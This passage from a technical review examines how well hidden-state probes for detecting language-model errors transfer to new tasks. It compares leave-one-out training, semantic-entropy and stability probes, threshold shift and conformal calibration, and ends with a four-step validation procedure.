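where $g$ is the shared difference, with length 1, and $s_i$ is the difference specific to dataset $i$, with length 2. More examples per dataset only make the estimate of $w$ more precise, including the part that will not transfer. More datasets shrink that part, because its length is $2/\sqrt{m}$. On a new dataset, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1+4/m)}}\right)$$

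| Training datasets | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 41 | 0.75 |

However many datasets were used for training, the score would not exceed 0.76, the score of the shared direction alone. A probe trained on the new dataset itself would score 0.94. These scores would be the same whether the dataset-specific part was a shortcut or a real skill-specific signal.

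Fine-tuning benefited even more from varied training tasks. With one type of training task, fine-tuning the whole model did worse on new tasks than the probe, but with all 14 types it did much better. The fine-tuned model's hidden states also separated right from wrong more clearly. When the team applied the original model's probes to them without retraining, accuracy rose from about 70% to 75%.

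### Training on three datasets

*The Confidence Manifold* tests the same idea on a smaller scale. Its TruthfulQA probes transferred poorly to SciQ (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (fact checking), so the team trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on a fourth. The table gives average AUROCs for the three test datasets. Only the GPT-2 models had no instruction tuning. The last column gives the average for probes trained on each test dataset itself, with slightly different settings.

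| Model | TruthfulQA only | Leave-one-out | Test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Leave-one-out training helped all five instruction-tuned models, and for Qwen2-7B it almost closed the gap. Mistral's transfer scores varied a lot between runs, so its jump from 0.39 to 0.81 is less certain than it looks. The GPT-2 models gained little, even though probes trained on the test datasets found some signal in them. Size or training could explain this, because the GPT-2 models were the only ones with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning.

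Some of the success may come from compressing the hidden states. The probes used only five numbers, computed with partial least squares, which finds combinations of the inputs that vary most closely with the labels. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER when it used all 3,584 numbers, and 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79 when it used five. Bhandari and colleagues found that transfer disappeared when they compressed hidden states to 16 numbers or fewer, but they kept the main patterns of variation without using the labels.

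For Qwen2-7B, the trained probe did no better than asking the model whether each answer was correct and using the probability of "yes" as the score. This much simpler method had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the three test datasets.

### The excluded HaluEval results

The averages leave out HaluEval, on which most of the probes trained on TruthfulQA ranked answers backwards. *The Confidence Manifold* justifies the omission on the grounds that HaluEval's items consist of a question, a passage and an answer, whereas TruthfulQA pairs truths with misconceptions. But a detector for unfamiliar tasks has to handle this kind of change, and the paper gives no leave-one-out score for HaluEval. If Qwen2-7B's HaluEval score had stayed at 0.24 under joint training, the same as with TruthfulQA alone, including it would have lowered the model's leave-one-out average from 0.91 to 0.74.

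A better reason to discount HaluEval is that its right and wrong answers seem to be distinguishable by their wording. GPT-2, the smallest model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval after training on it but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. A model this weak is unlikely to contain the facts needed to tell which of HaluEval's answers are right. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's baseline, which compared only the wording of the answers, also reached 0.98. Poor transfer to HaluEval may therefore have little to do with correctness.

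GPT-2 scored 0.84 on FEVER, which is included in the averages. This is far above its scores on the other two test datasets, so FEVER's false claims may also have recognisable wording. The team did check for simple shortcuts on TruthfulQA, where a probe that used only answer length scored 0.54.

### Training on six sets of the models' own answers

Azizian and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test on answers the models had written themselves. They trained a linear probe on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the seventh. Whichever dataset they left out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset.

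They also tried a more flexible detector, a mixture of probes, made up of 16 small neural networks called experts and a gate that selects experts based on the hidden state. In principle, it could learn a separate correctness signal for each skill and apply the right one to each answer. But after training on six datasets, it did no better on the seventh than the linear probe had, even when the team used labelled answers from the seventh dataset to choose settings such as the learning rate.

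A likely reason is that the gate has no basis for choosing an expert on a new task. The hidden states for biology questions, for example, form their own cluster, and a gate trained without biology has never had to match that cluster to an expert. Azizian and colleagues conclude that transfer is limited by the tasks' separate correctness directions rather than by the probe's design. Extra flexibility was not enough, but all the flexible probes were trained on the same six datasets, so more varied data might have helped.

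### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the papers use different baselines. Liu and colleagues and *The Confidence Manifold* emphasise the improvement over a probe trained on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap to a probe trained on the target task. The improvement and the gap can both be large. In the idealised example, training on six datasets instead of one raises the transfer score from 0.62 to 0.71, still far below the 0.94 of a probe trained on the target task. Liu and colleagues also found such a gap, with logistic regression 69% accurate on new types of task and 79% accurate once its training data included the test dataset.

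However, the standards cannot fully explain the difference in results. Qwen2-7B's probes came within about 0.03 of those trained on the test datasets after training on only three datasets. Azizian and colleagues trained probes for the closely related Qwen 2.5 7B on six datasets, and these still fell well short.

The studies also used different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues and *The Confidence Manifold* had models read supplied answers, and the wrong ones may share other features besides being wrong. In Liu and colleagues' collection, GPT-4 invented the false answers for eight of the 49 datasets, including four of the eight used for testing. For most of the others, the team picked a wrong option from the dataset or reversed a label. A probe could therefore have learned the style of GPT-4's invented answers and recognized it in the test datasets, which would not help it detect errors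 in a model's own answers.

Some of the results fit this hypothesis. Adding examples from the test dataset to the training data improved logistic regression from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries and from 81% to 96% on another, but only from 71% to 75% on TriviaQA. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, while the correct ones came from the datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style from longer texts.

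GPT-4's style does not explain the success on new tasks. If transfer had depended on recognising that style, scores should have been much higher on the four test datasets with false answers from GPT-4 than on the four that used the datasets' own wrong options. In the cross-task setting, the difference-of-means method averaged 69% on the first group and 72% on the second, while logistic regression averaged 70% and 69%.

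A broader artefact is still possible, because a probe may detect any text that is unlikely under the tested model, whoever wrote it. The probe would have to use more than the answer's probability, since a classifier based on that probability was only 61% accurate in the cross-task setting.

Question difficulty offers another explanation, with the opposite implication. *The Confidence Manifold* pairs a correct and a wrong answer to each TruthfulQA question, so the difficulty of the question cannot predict the label, as it can with a model's own answers. Signs of difficulty, such as obscure names in trivia and long calculations in arithmetic, probably vary between tasks. If so, the probes that Azizian and colleagues trained may have relied on signs that do not transfer, while probes trained on the supplied pairs had to use a more general signal.

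An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the model, questions and layer the same and comparing two sets of answers, one supplied and one written by the model. Researchers would train a leave-one-out probe on each set, then test both probes on both kinds of answers from a new dataset. If the probe trained on supplied answers worked only on supplied answers, artefacts would be the likely cause. If, as well as working on supplied answers, it beat the other probe on the model's own answers, the difficulty explanation would be more plausible.

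Two more tests would make the result clearer. One would compare scores only among different answers to the same question, so that question difficulty is held constant. The other would train a classifier on the wording of Liu and colleagues' 41 datasets, without hidden states, as Garg did for true and false statements. If that classifier reached 70% on the new types of task, wording alone could explain their main result.

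### High scores on tasks already seen

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a stronger result than any of the leave-one-out tests, but its probe was trained on pooled data from all ten domains. In each domain, including sycophantic lying, this probe did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain.

However, as the earlier two-task example showed, a probe can do well on every task it has seen by adding up unrelated directions. With $k$ such directions of equal length, the sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. If the averages for correct and wrong answers are $d$ standard deviations apart in each task, the AUROC formula for round clouds gives a score on every one of the $k$ tasks of

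$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2k}}\right)$$

| Tasks in the sum | $d=2$ | $d=4$ | $d=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Any new, unrelated task* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is why a detector's success on pooled data does not show that it will work on unfamiliar tasks. The domains in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* were easy to classify, so a sum could have done well on them. The paper warns that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lying.

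Pooled results can still be evidence that tasks share something, if the accuracy is too high for a sum of unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues' in-domain probe was 79% accurate after training on 49 datasets. If the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers form round clouds, and the threshold is halfway between their averages, this accuracy requires the averages to be about 1.6 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. A sum of 49 unrelated directions keeps only a seventh of each task's separation, so the averages would have to be about 11 standard deviations apart along each task's own best direction. A probe trained on one of these tasks would then make almost no errors. But their TruthfulQA probe was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA, which corresponds to less than two standard deviations. If TruthfulQA is typical, the datasets must have a good deal in common, though what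 they share could be an artefact as easily as a correctness signal.

Azizian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a pooled test. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven probes trained separately, and both did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. They argue that the separate probes' directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere when added.

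Directions that overlap because of a shared signal reinforce each other when added. In the idealised example with a shared direction, the sum of the separate difference-of-means probes points in exactly the same direction as the pooled probe. The two should therefore match with or without a shared signal.

The small loss is, if anything, evidence against seven unrelated signals. If activations varied equally in every direction, a task-specific AUROC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.65 when seven orthogonal directions were summed. Either the tasks share some signal, or each direction varies so little on the other six tasks that adding it introduces little noise. In both cases, the pooled probe was trained on labelled answers from every task, so its performance does not show that it would transfer to a new one. The same team's leave-one-out probes did much worse.

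### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

More datasets are not the only way to seek better transfer. Bhandari and colleagues changed the labels to make shortcuts less useful, and Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, dropped correctness labels altogether. Their target is semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among a model's repeated answers to one question. If $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

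$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

If a model names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut three times and New Haven twice, the entropy of its answers is $-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.67$. If all five answers agree, the entropy is zero. Measuring entropy for every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues do it only for the training data. They divide the questions into high and low entropy and train a logistic regression to predict the category from a single hidden state.

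They found that these probes generalise better to new datasets than probes trained on correctness. The training labels come from the model's own behaviour, so they are not affected by errors in a dataset's answer key or by an answer-matching rule that suits only one dataset. According to Azizian and colleagues, who reviewed the work, the choice of layer also matters less when the probe has to transfer.

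However, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy misses consistent mistakes, as semantic entropy itself does. If a model gives the same wrong answer five times, its entropy is zero. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy itself in four models, while probes trained on correctness scored 0.80 to 0.94. Probes trained to predict entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Their better transfer is therefore of limited use on tasks where the model makes confident mistakes.

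### Training for stability

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, propose a different general signal, stability. They hypothesise that when a model knows a fact, small changes to the question leave its answer intact, and that hallucinations occur where small changes alter the answer. The probes are named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose theory describes when a disturbed system returns to equilibrium.

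Their probe is a small neural network that reads hidden states from three layers. During training, the team disturbs the input by swapping words, inserting random tokens or adding noise to the hidden states. The size of a disturbance is $\delta = 1-\cos(h,h_\delta)$, where $h$ and $h_\delta$ are the hidden states before and after. The probe outputs a confidence $V(h,\delta)$, and the training loss is

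$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{correctness}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\delta}\right)\right]$$

The first term is an ordinary loss for predicting correctness from the undisturbed input. The second penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows.

Luan and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), given here in percent. Chance level for AUPRC is the share of positive examples, rather than 50% as for AUROC, so these scores can't be compared with AUROCs or across datasets.

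| Model | CoQA, transfer | CoQA, in-domain | PopQA, transfer | PopQA, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 76 | 54 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 81 | 53 | 67 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 73 | 89 | 49 | 64 |
| Falcon 7B | 48 | 66 | 40 | 61 |

The transferred probes beat every method based on stated confidence or output probabilities. On PopQA, for example, the best of those methods scored between 14 and 27, depending on the model. The transferred probes scored 5 to 21 points lower than probes trained on the test dataset. The paper's text gives a range of 5 to 16, which holds only without Falcon 7B.

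These results do not show that stability training improves transfer, because the transfer test has no ordinary probe for comparison. On TriviaQA itself, removing the second term from the loss lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, so the term helps within a dataset. The transfer test also covers only question answering, so it does not measure transfer to arithmetic or common-sense reasoning.

### Learning from other models' records

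*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, instead of using the tested model's hidden states. The training data records which questions other models answered correctly. The fine-tuned model receives a question, the name of the model that answered and the full response, then predicts "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is its confidence that the response is correct.

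The approach is based on their finding that models have little privileged information about their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues found similar results with probes, except for a small advantage on factual questions. If a model's hidden states contain little information that an outside model lacks, a detector can learn from many models at once.

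The main version was trained on eight models' answers to MMLU and transferred well to models not included in its training. On Phi-3-mini's answers it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a version trained on Phi-3-mini itself. On Qwen3-32B's answers, the main version and one trained on Qwen3-32B itself both scored about 0.88.

The MMLU-trained model also transferred well to a new dataset, as measured by AUROC. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a model trained on TriviaQA and 0.839 for an untrained method based on asking whether the answer is correct. The comparison between the two trained models somewhat favours the MMLU-trained one, because it learned from eight models' answers and the other learned from only one model's.

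The result is also not evidence of a general signal in hidden states. Much of the detector's ability comes from its knowledge of the subject matter, since its accuracy rose by about seven percentage points when it was given the other model's answer as well as the question. It can use knowledge of the right answer to detect a wrong one, which may not work on questions too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. Running a second language model also takes far more computation than applying a probe to hidden states that the first has already computed.

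The detector's probabilities transferred much worse than its ranking. On TriviaQA, they differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting them with labelled answers from 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the difference to 0.031.

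## Setting thresholds when the task is unfamiliar

A deployed detector has to accept or reject each answer, so its developers must choose a threshold. AUROC does not depend on that threshold, so a detector can keep a high AUROC on a new task and still accept most of the wrong answers.

### Equal AUROC, different decisions

Suppose that on task A, correct answers score around +1 and wrong ones around −1, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0 accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones. On task B, every score is 1.5 higher. The AUROC is 0.92 on both tasks, but on task B the same threshold accepts 99% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones.

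How far users can trust an accepted answer also depends on how often the model is right. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is correct, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)f}$$

| | 60% of answers correct | 20% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Task A's scores | 89% | 57% |
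| Task B's scores | 68% | 26% |

If both change at once, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 89% to 26%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would undo the shift in scores, but only 57% of accepted answers would be correct. Restoring 89% would require a threshold of about 2.7, which rejects 59% of the correct answers.

Comparing average scores requires no labels, but it mismeasures the shift when the tasks differ in their share of correct answers. In this example, the average score is 0.2 on task A, where 60% of answers are correct, and 0.9 on task B, where 20% are. The averages differ by only 0.7, although the scores moved by 1.5, because the additional wrong answers lower task B's average. A threshold of 0.7 would still accept 42% of wrong answers on task B.

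Real error rates can vary this widely, as they did between RAGTruth's tasks. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on largely the same programming problems in several languages. The model's programs passed the tests 42% of the time in Python and 24% in C++. If a detector accepted correct and incorrect programs at the same rates as in task A, 79% of the accepted Python programs would be correct, but only 63% of the accepted C++ programs would be.

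### Thresholds that moved in real tests

Some of the clearest measurements of how thresholds transfer come from probes that detect compliance rather than correctness. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested these probes on every pairing of 20 domains. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, so the probes ranked examples almost as well in new domains. But a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median false positive rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

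A new threshold can't repair every failure. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes threshold shift, where the scores move but keep their order, from ranking collapse, where the order breaks down. Its probes for hazardous requests had both problems. A threshold set for 5% false positives produced a false positive rate of up to 79.5% on another benchmark, and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the target. Transferred error detectors often have AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67 too, so many would need retraining as well as a new threshold.

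Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) studied a task closer to error detection in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on medical exam questions with supplied answers, then tested them on the same kind of material rewritten in other styles. For Llama 3 8B, the best cutoff on the probe's estimated probability was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical shorthand and 0.04 for casual writing.

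These swings in the best cutoff matter less than their size suggests. Many of the probe's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the cutoff could affect few answers. The best cutoffs were only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than a fixed cutoff of 0.5, even though Mishra and colleagues chose them on the test data.

A fixed cutoff failed badly in some cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that a cutoff of 0.5 accepted 66% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones in textbook prose, but only 11% and 4% in clinical shorthand. The detector had become too strict, and its AUROC had also fallen from 0.77 to 0.61.

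A large gain in accuracy from choosing a new threshold may also be weak evidence that the probe works. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a probe to decide when a video model had seen enough to answer. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% with the original threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the original threshold had given nearly every case the rarer label. In that case, giving every case the other label would score about 86% without any probe.

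### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that bounds an error rate. Suppose a developer wants a detector to accept at most 30% of wrong answers and has nine wrong answers from the task, sorted by score. The method puts the threshold at the seventh-lowest score. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, and the detector accepts it only in the top three places, so the chance of accepting it is 30%. With $n$ wrong answers and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

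$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the lowest. The bound holds for any distribution of scores and any detector. If the detector is useless, the method still keeps wrong acceptances to 30%, but it rejects about 70% of correct answers too.

The calculation assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to hidden-state probes, states the same condition. Changing the task usually violates this assumption. In the earlier example, calibrating on task A for a 30% target gives a threshold of about −0.48, which accepts 84% of wrong answers on task B.

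*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used probes to predict when a robot would fail at a task. Despite its guarantee, one conformal method for setting thresholds met its false-positive target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Another method, Learn-then-Test, met its targets far more often, partly because it sets no threshold when the calibration data cannot support the target.

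The standard guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can miss the target even when the task stays the same. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) calibrated a system that answers only when enough of its sampled solutions agree, giving more weight to better-rated solutions. On hard mathematics problems with a 10% target, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to 9.4% of questions on average, but the share exceeded 10% for 40% of the calibration sets.

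### Azizian and colleagues' test on held-out tasks

Azizian and colleagues tested conformal thresholds for error detectors when the task changes. They trained on all tasks but one and aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on the remaining task. They compared the probe's default threshold with standard conformal prediction and a version designed for multiple tasks. The last two columns below are approximate because they apply the formula for accepted answers to the average rates.

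| Method | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean (recall) | Accepted answers correct, if 60% of all answers are | Accepted answers correct, if 20% of all answers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 70% | 28% |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 77% | 36% |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 80% | 40% |

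Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. A user with one unfamiliar task cannot tell whether it is one of these cases.

Standard conformal prediction accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than the default threshold did. On a single task, moving the threshold raises or lowers both acceptance rates together. So if both methods used the same scores, the default threshold must have been too low on some tasks and too high on others.

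The multi-task version kept even the 80th percentile below 0.30, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. The answers it accepted would be only slightly more reliable than those accepted under standard conformal prediction. If the model were right 20% of the time, most accepted answers would still be wrong.

Azizian and colleagues attribute this caution to probes whose directions do not match the new task. The calibration method may also have contributed. To get enough tasks for the multi-task version, they randomly split each calibration task into subtasks of 1,000 examples. Random subtasks of one task resemble each other far more than two real tasks do, so the subtasks provide little information about how much scores vary between real tasks.

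### How many labels the new task needs

A few dozen labelled examples can be enough to reset a threshold. Gu and colleagues wanted their system to answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly. They calibrated it on 200 questions from one mathematics dataset and tested it on another, then recalibrated it with 25 labelled questions from the second dataset. Their scores come from votes rather than hidden states, but the threshold problem is the same.

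| Model | Calibrated on → tested on | Wrong, original threshold | Questions answered | Wrong, after 25 labels | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% | 62% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 14.0% | 82% | 8.5% | 68% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 2.1% | 65% | 6.6% | 86% |
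| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 0.1% | 9% | 6.4% | 91% |

Gemma's failure on MATH clearly shows the effect of a changed error rate. The model was wrong on 9% of GSM8K problems, so it could meet the 10% target while answering almost everything. It was wrong on 41% of MATH problems, and the threshold from GSM8K let nearly all of those errors through. Calibrating on MATH had the opposite effect on GSM8K, where the system declined 91% of questions, most of which it could have answered correctly.

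Recalibration brought every average below the target but did not improve the ranking. On MATH, Gemma then answered 19% of questions and got 6.1% of all questions wrong, so about a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A developer who cares about the reliability of accepted answers should instead set a target for the error rate among those answers.

Stricter targets need more labelled calibration questions. For a target of $\alpha$, Gu and colleagues' method needs at least $1/\alpha-1$, which is 9 for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, it declines every question. Even 19 can be too few in practice. On hard mathematics with a 5% target, Qwen3-8B answered 22% of questions with 20 calibration questions and 45% with 200.

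More labels from the original task can't replace labels from the new one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a probe's values to rescale a model's confidence without changing its ranking. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.096 to 0.047 on familiar data, but barely changed it on unfamiliar data, where it went from 0.228 to 0.233.

If the old detector's scores no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones, the labels are needed to train a new detector. Armstrong and colleagues found that 50 labelled questions were enough to learn a useful direction for a task, and that 100 did no better in the two models for which they report both. However, they subtract the hidden states for wrong options from the hidden state for the correct one, which cancels out much of what the question contributes. A detector trained on single answers written by the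 model lacks this advantage and may need many more examples.

### A validation procedure

The evidence supports a four-step test before anyone relies on a detector for a new kind of task.

1. **Hold out whole tasks.** Developers should keep each test task out of every choice, including the layer, the token and the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each writing style using test labels, AUROC fell by 0.095 on average outside textbook prose. When they chose it on textbook prose alone, the fall was 0.160.

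2. **Report each task separately.** Merged tasks can inflate AUROC, and an average can conceal a task on which the detector accepts most wrong answers. For each task, a report should give the AUROC, the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted at the chosen threshold, and the model's error rate. If the detector will choose between several answers to one question, it also needs a test within questions. After a change of programming language, Campos and colleagues' predictors of program correctness had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 overall, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem.

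3. **Compare with output probabilities.** Campos and colleagues asked each model whether its own program was correct and compared a probe with the probability of "yes". For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.69 when the programming language changed, while the probability stayed at about 0.69 to 0.70. The probe's whole advantage had disappeared. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe fell from 0.88 to 0.79 and stayed slightly ahead of the probability, at 0.76. Output probabilities need their own threshold for each task too. With two possible answers, for example, the more probable one always has at least half of their combined probability, while with five it can have little more than a fifth.

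4. **Recalibrate on target data, then check on fresh examples.** The labelled answers should come from the model and the kind of questions that the detector will face. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set for 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts gave 27% to 31% on another, and recalibrating on prompts from the second set brought the rate back to about 5%.

The check in the last step needs enough wrong answers. If a detector's true rate of accepting wrong answers is 16%, an estimate from 50 wrong answers will typically be within about 10 percentage points of that rate, and an estimate from 200 within about 5. When the model is wrong only 10% of the time, developers need to label about 500 answers to find 50 wrong ones. If no threshold meets the target on these examples while accepting a useful share of correct answers, the developers need a better detector or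 another way to check the answers.
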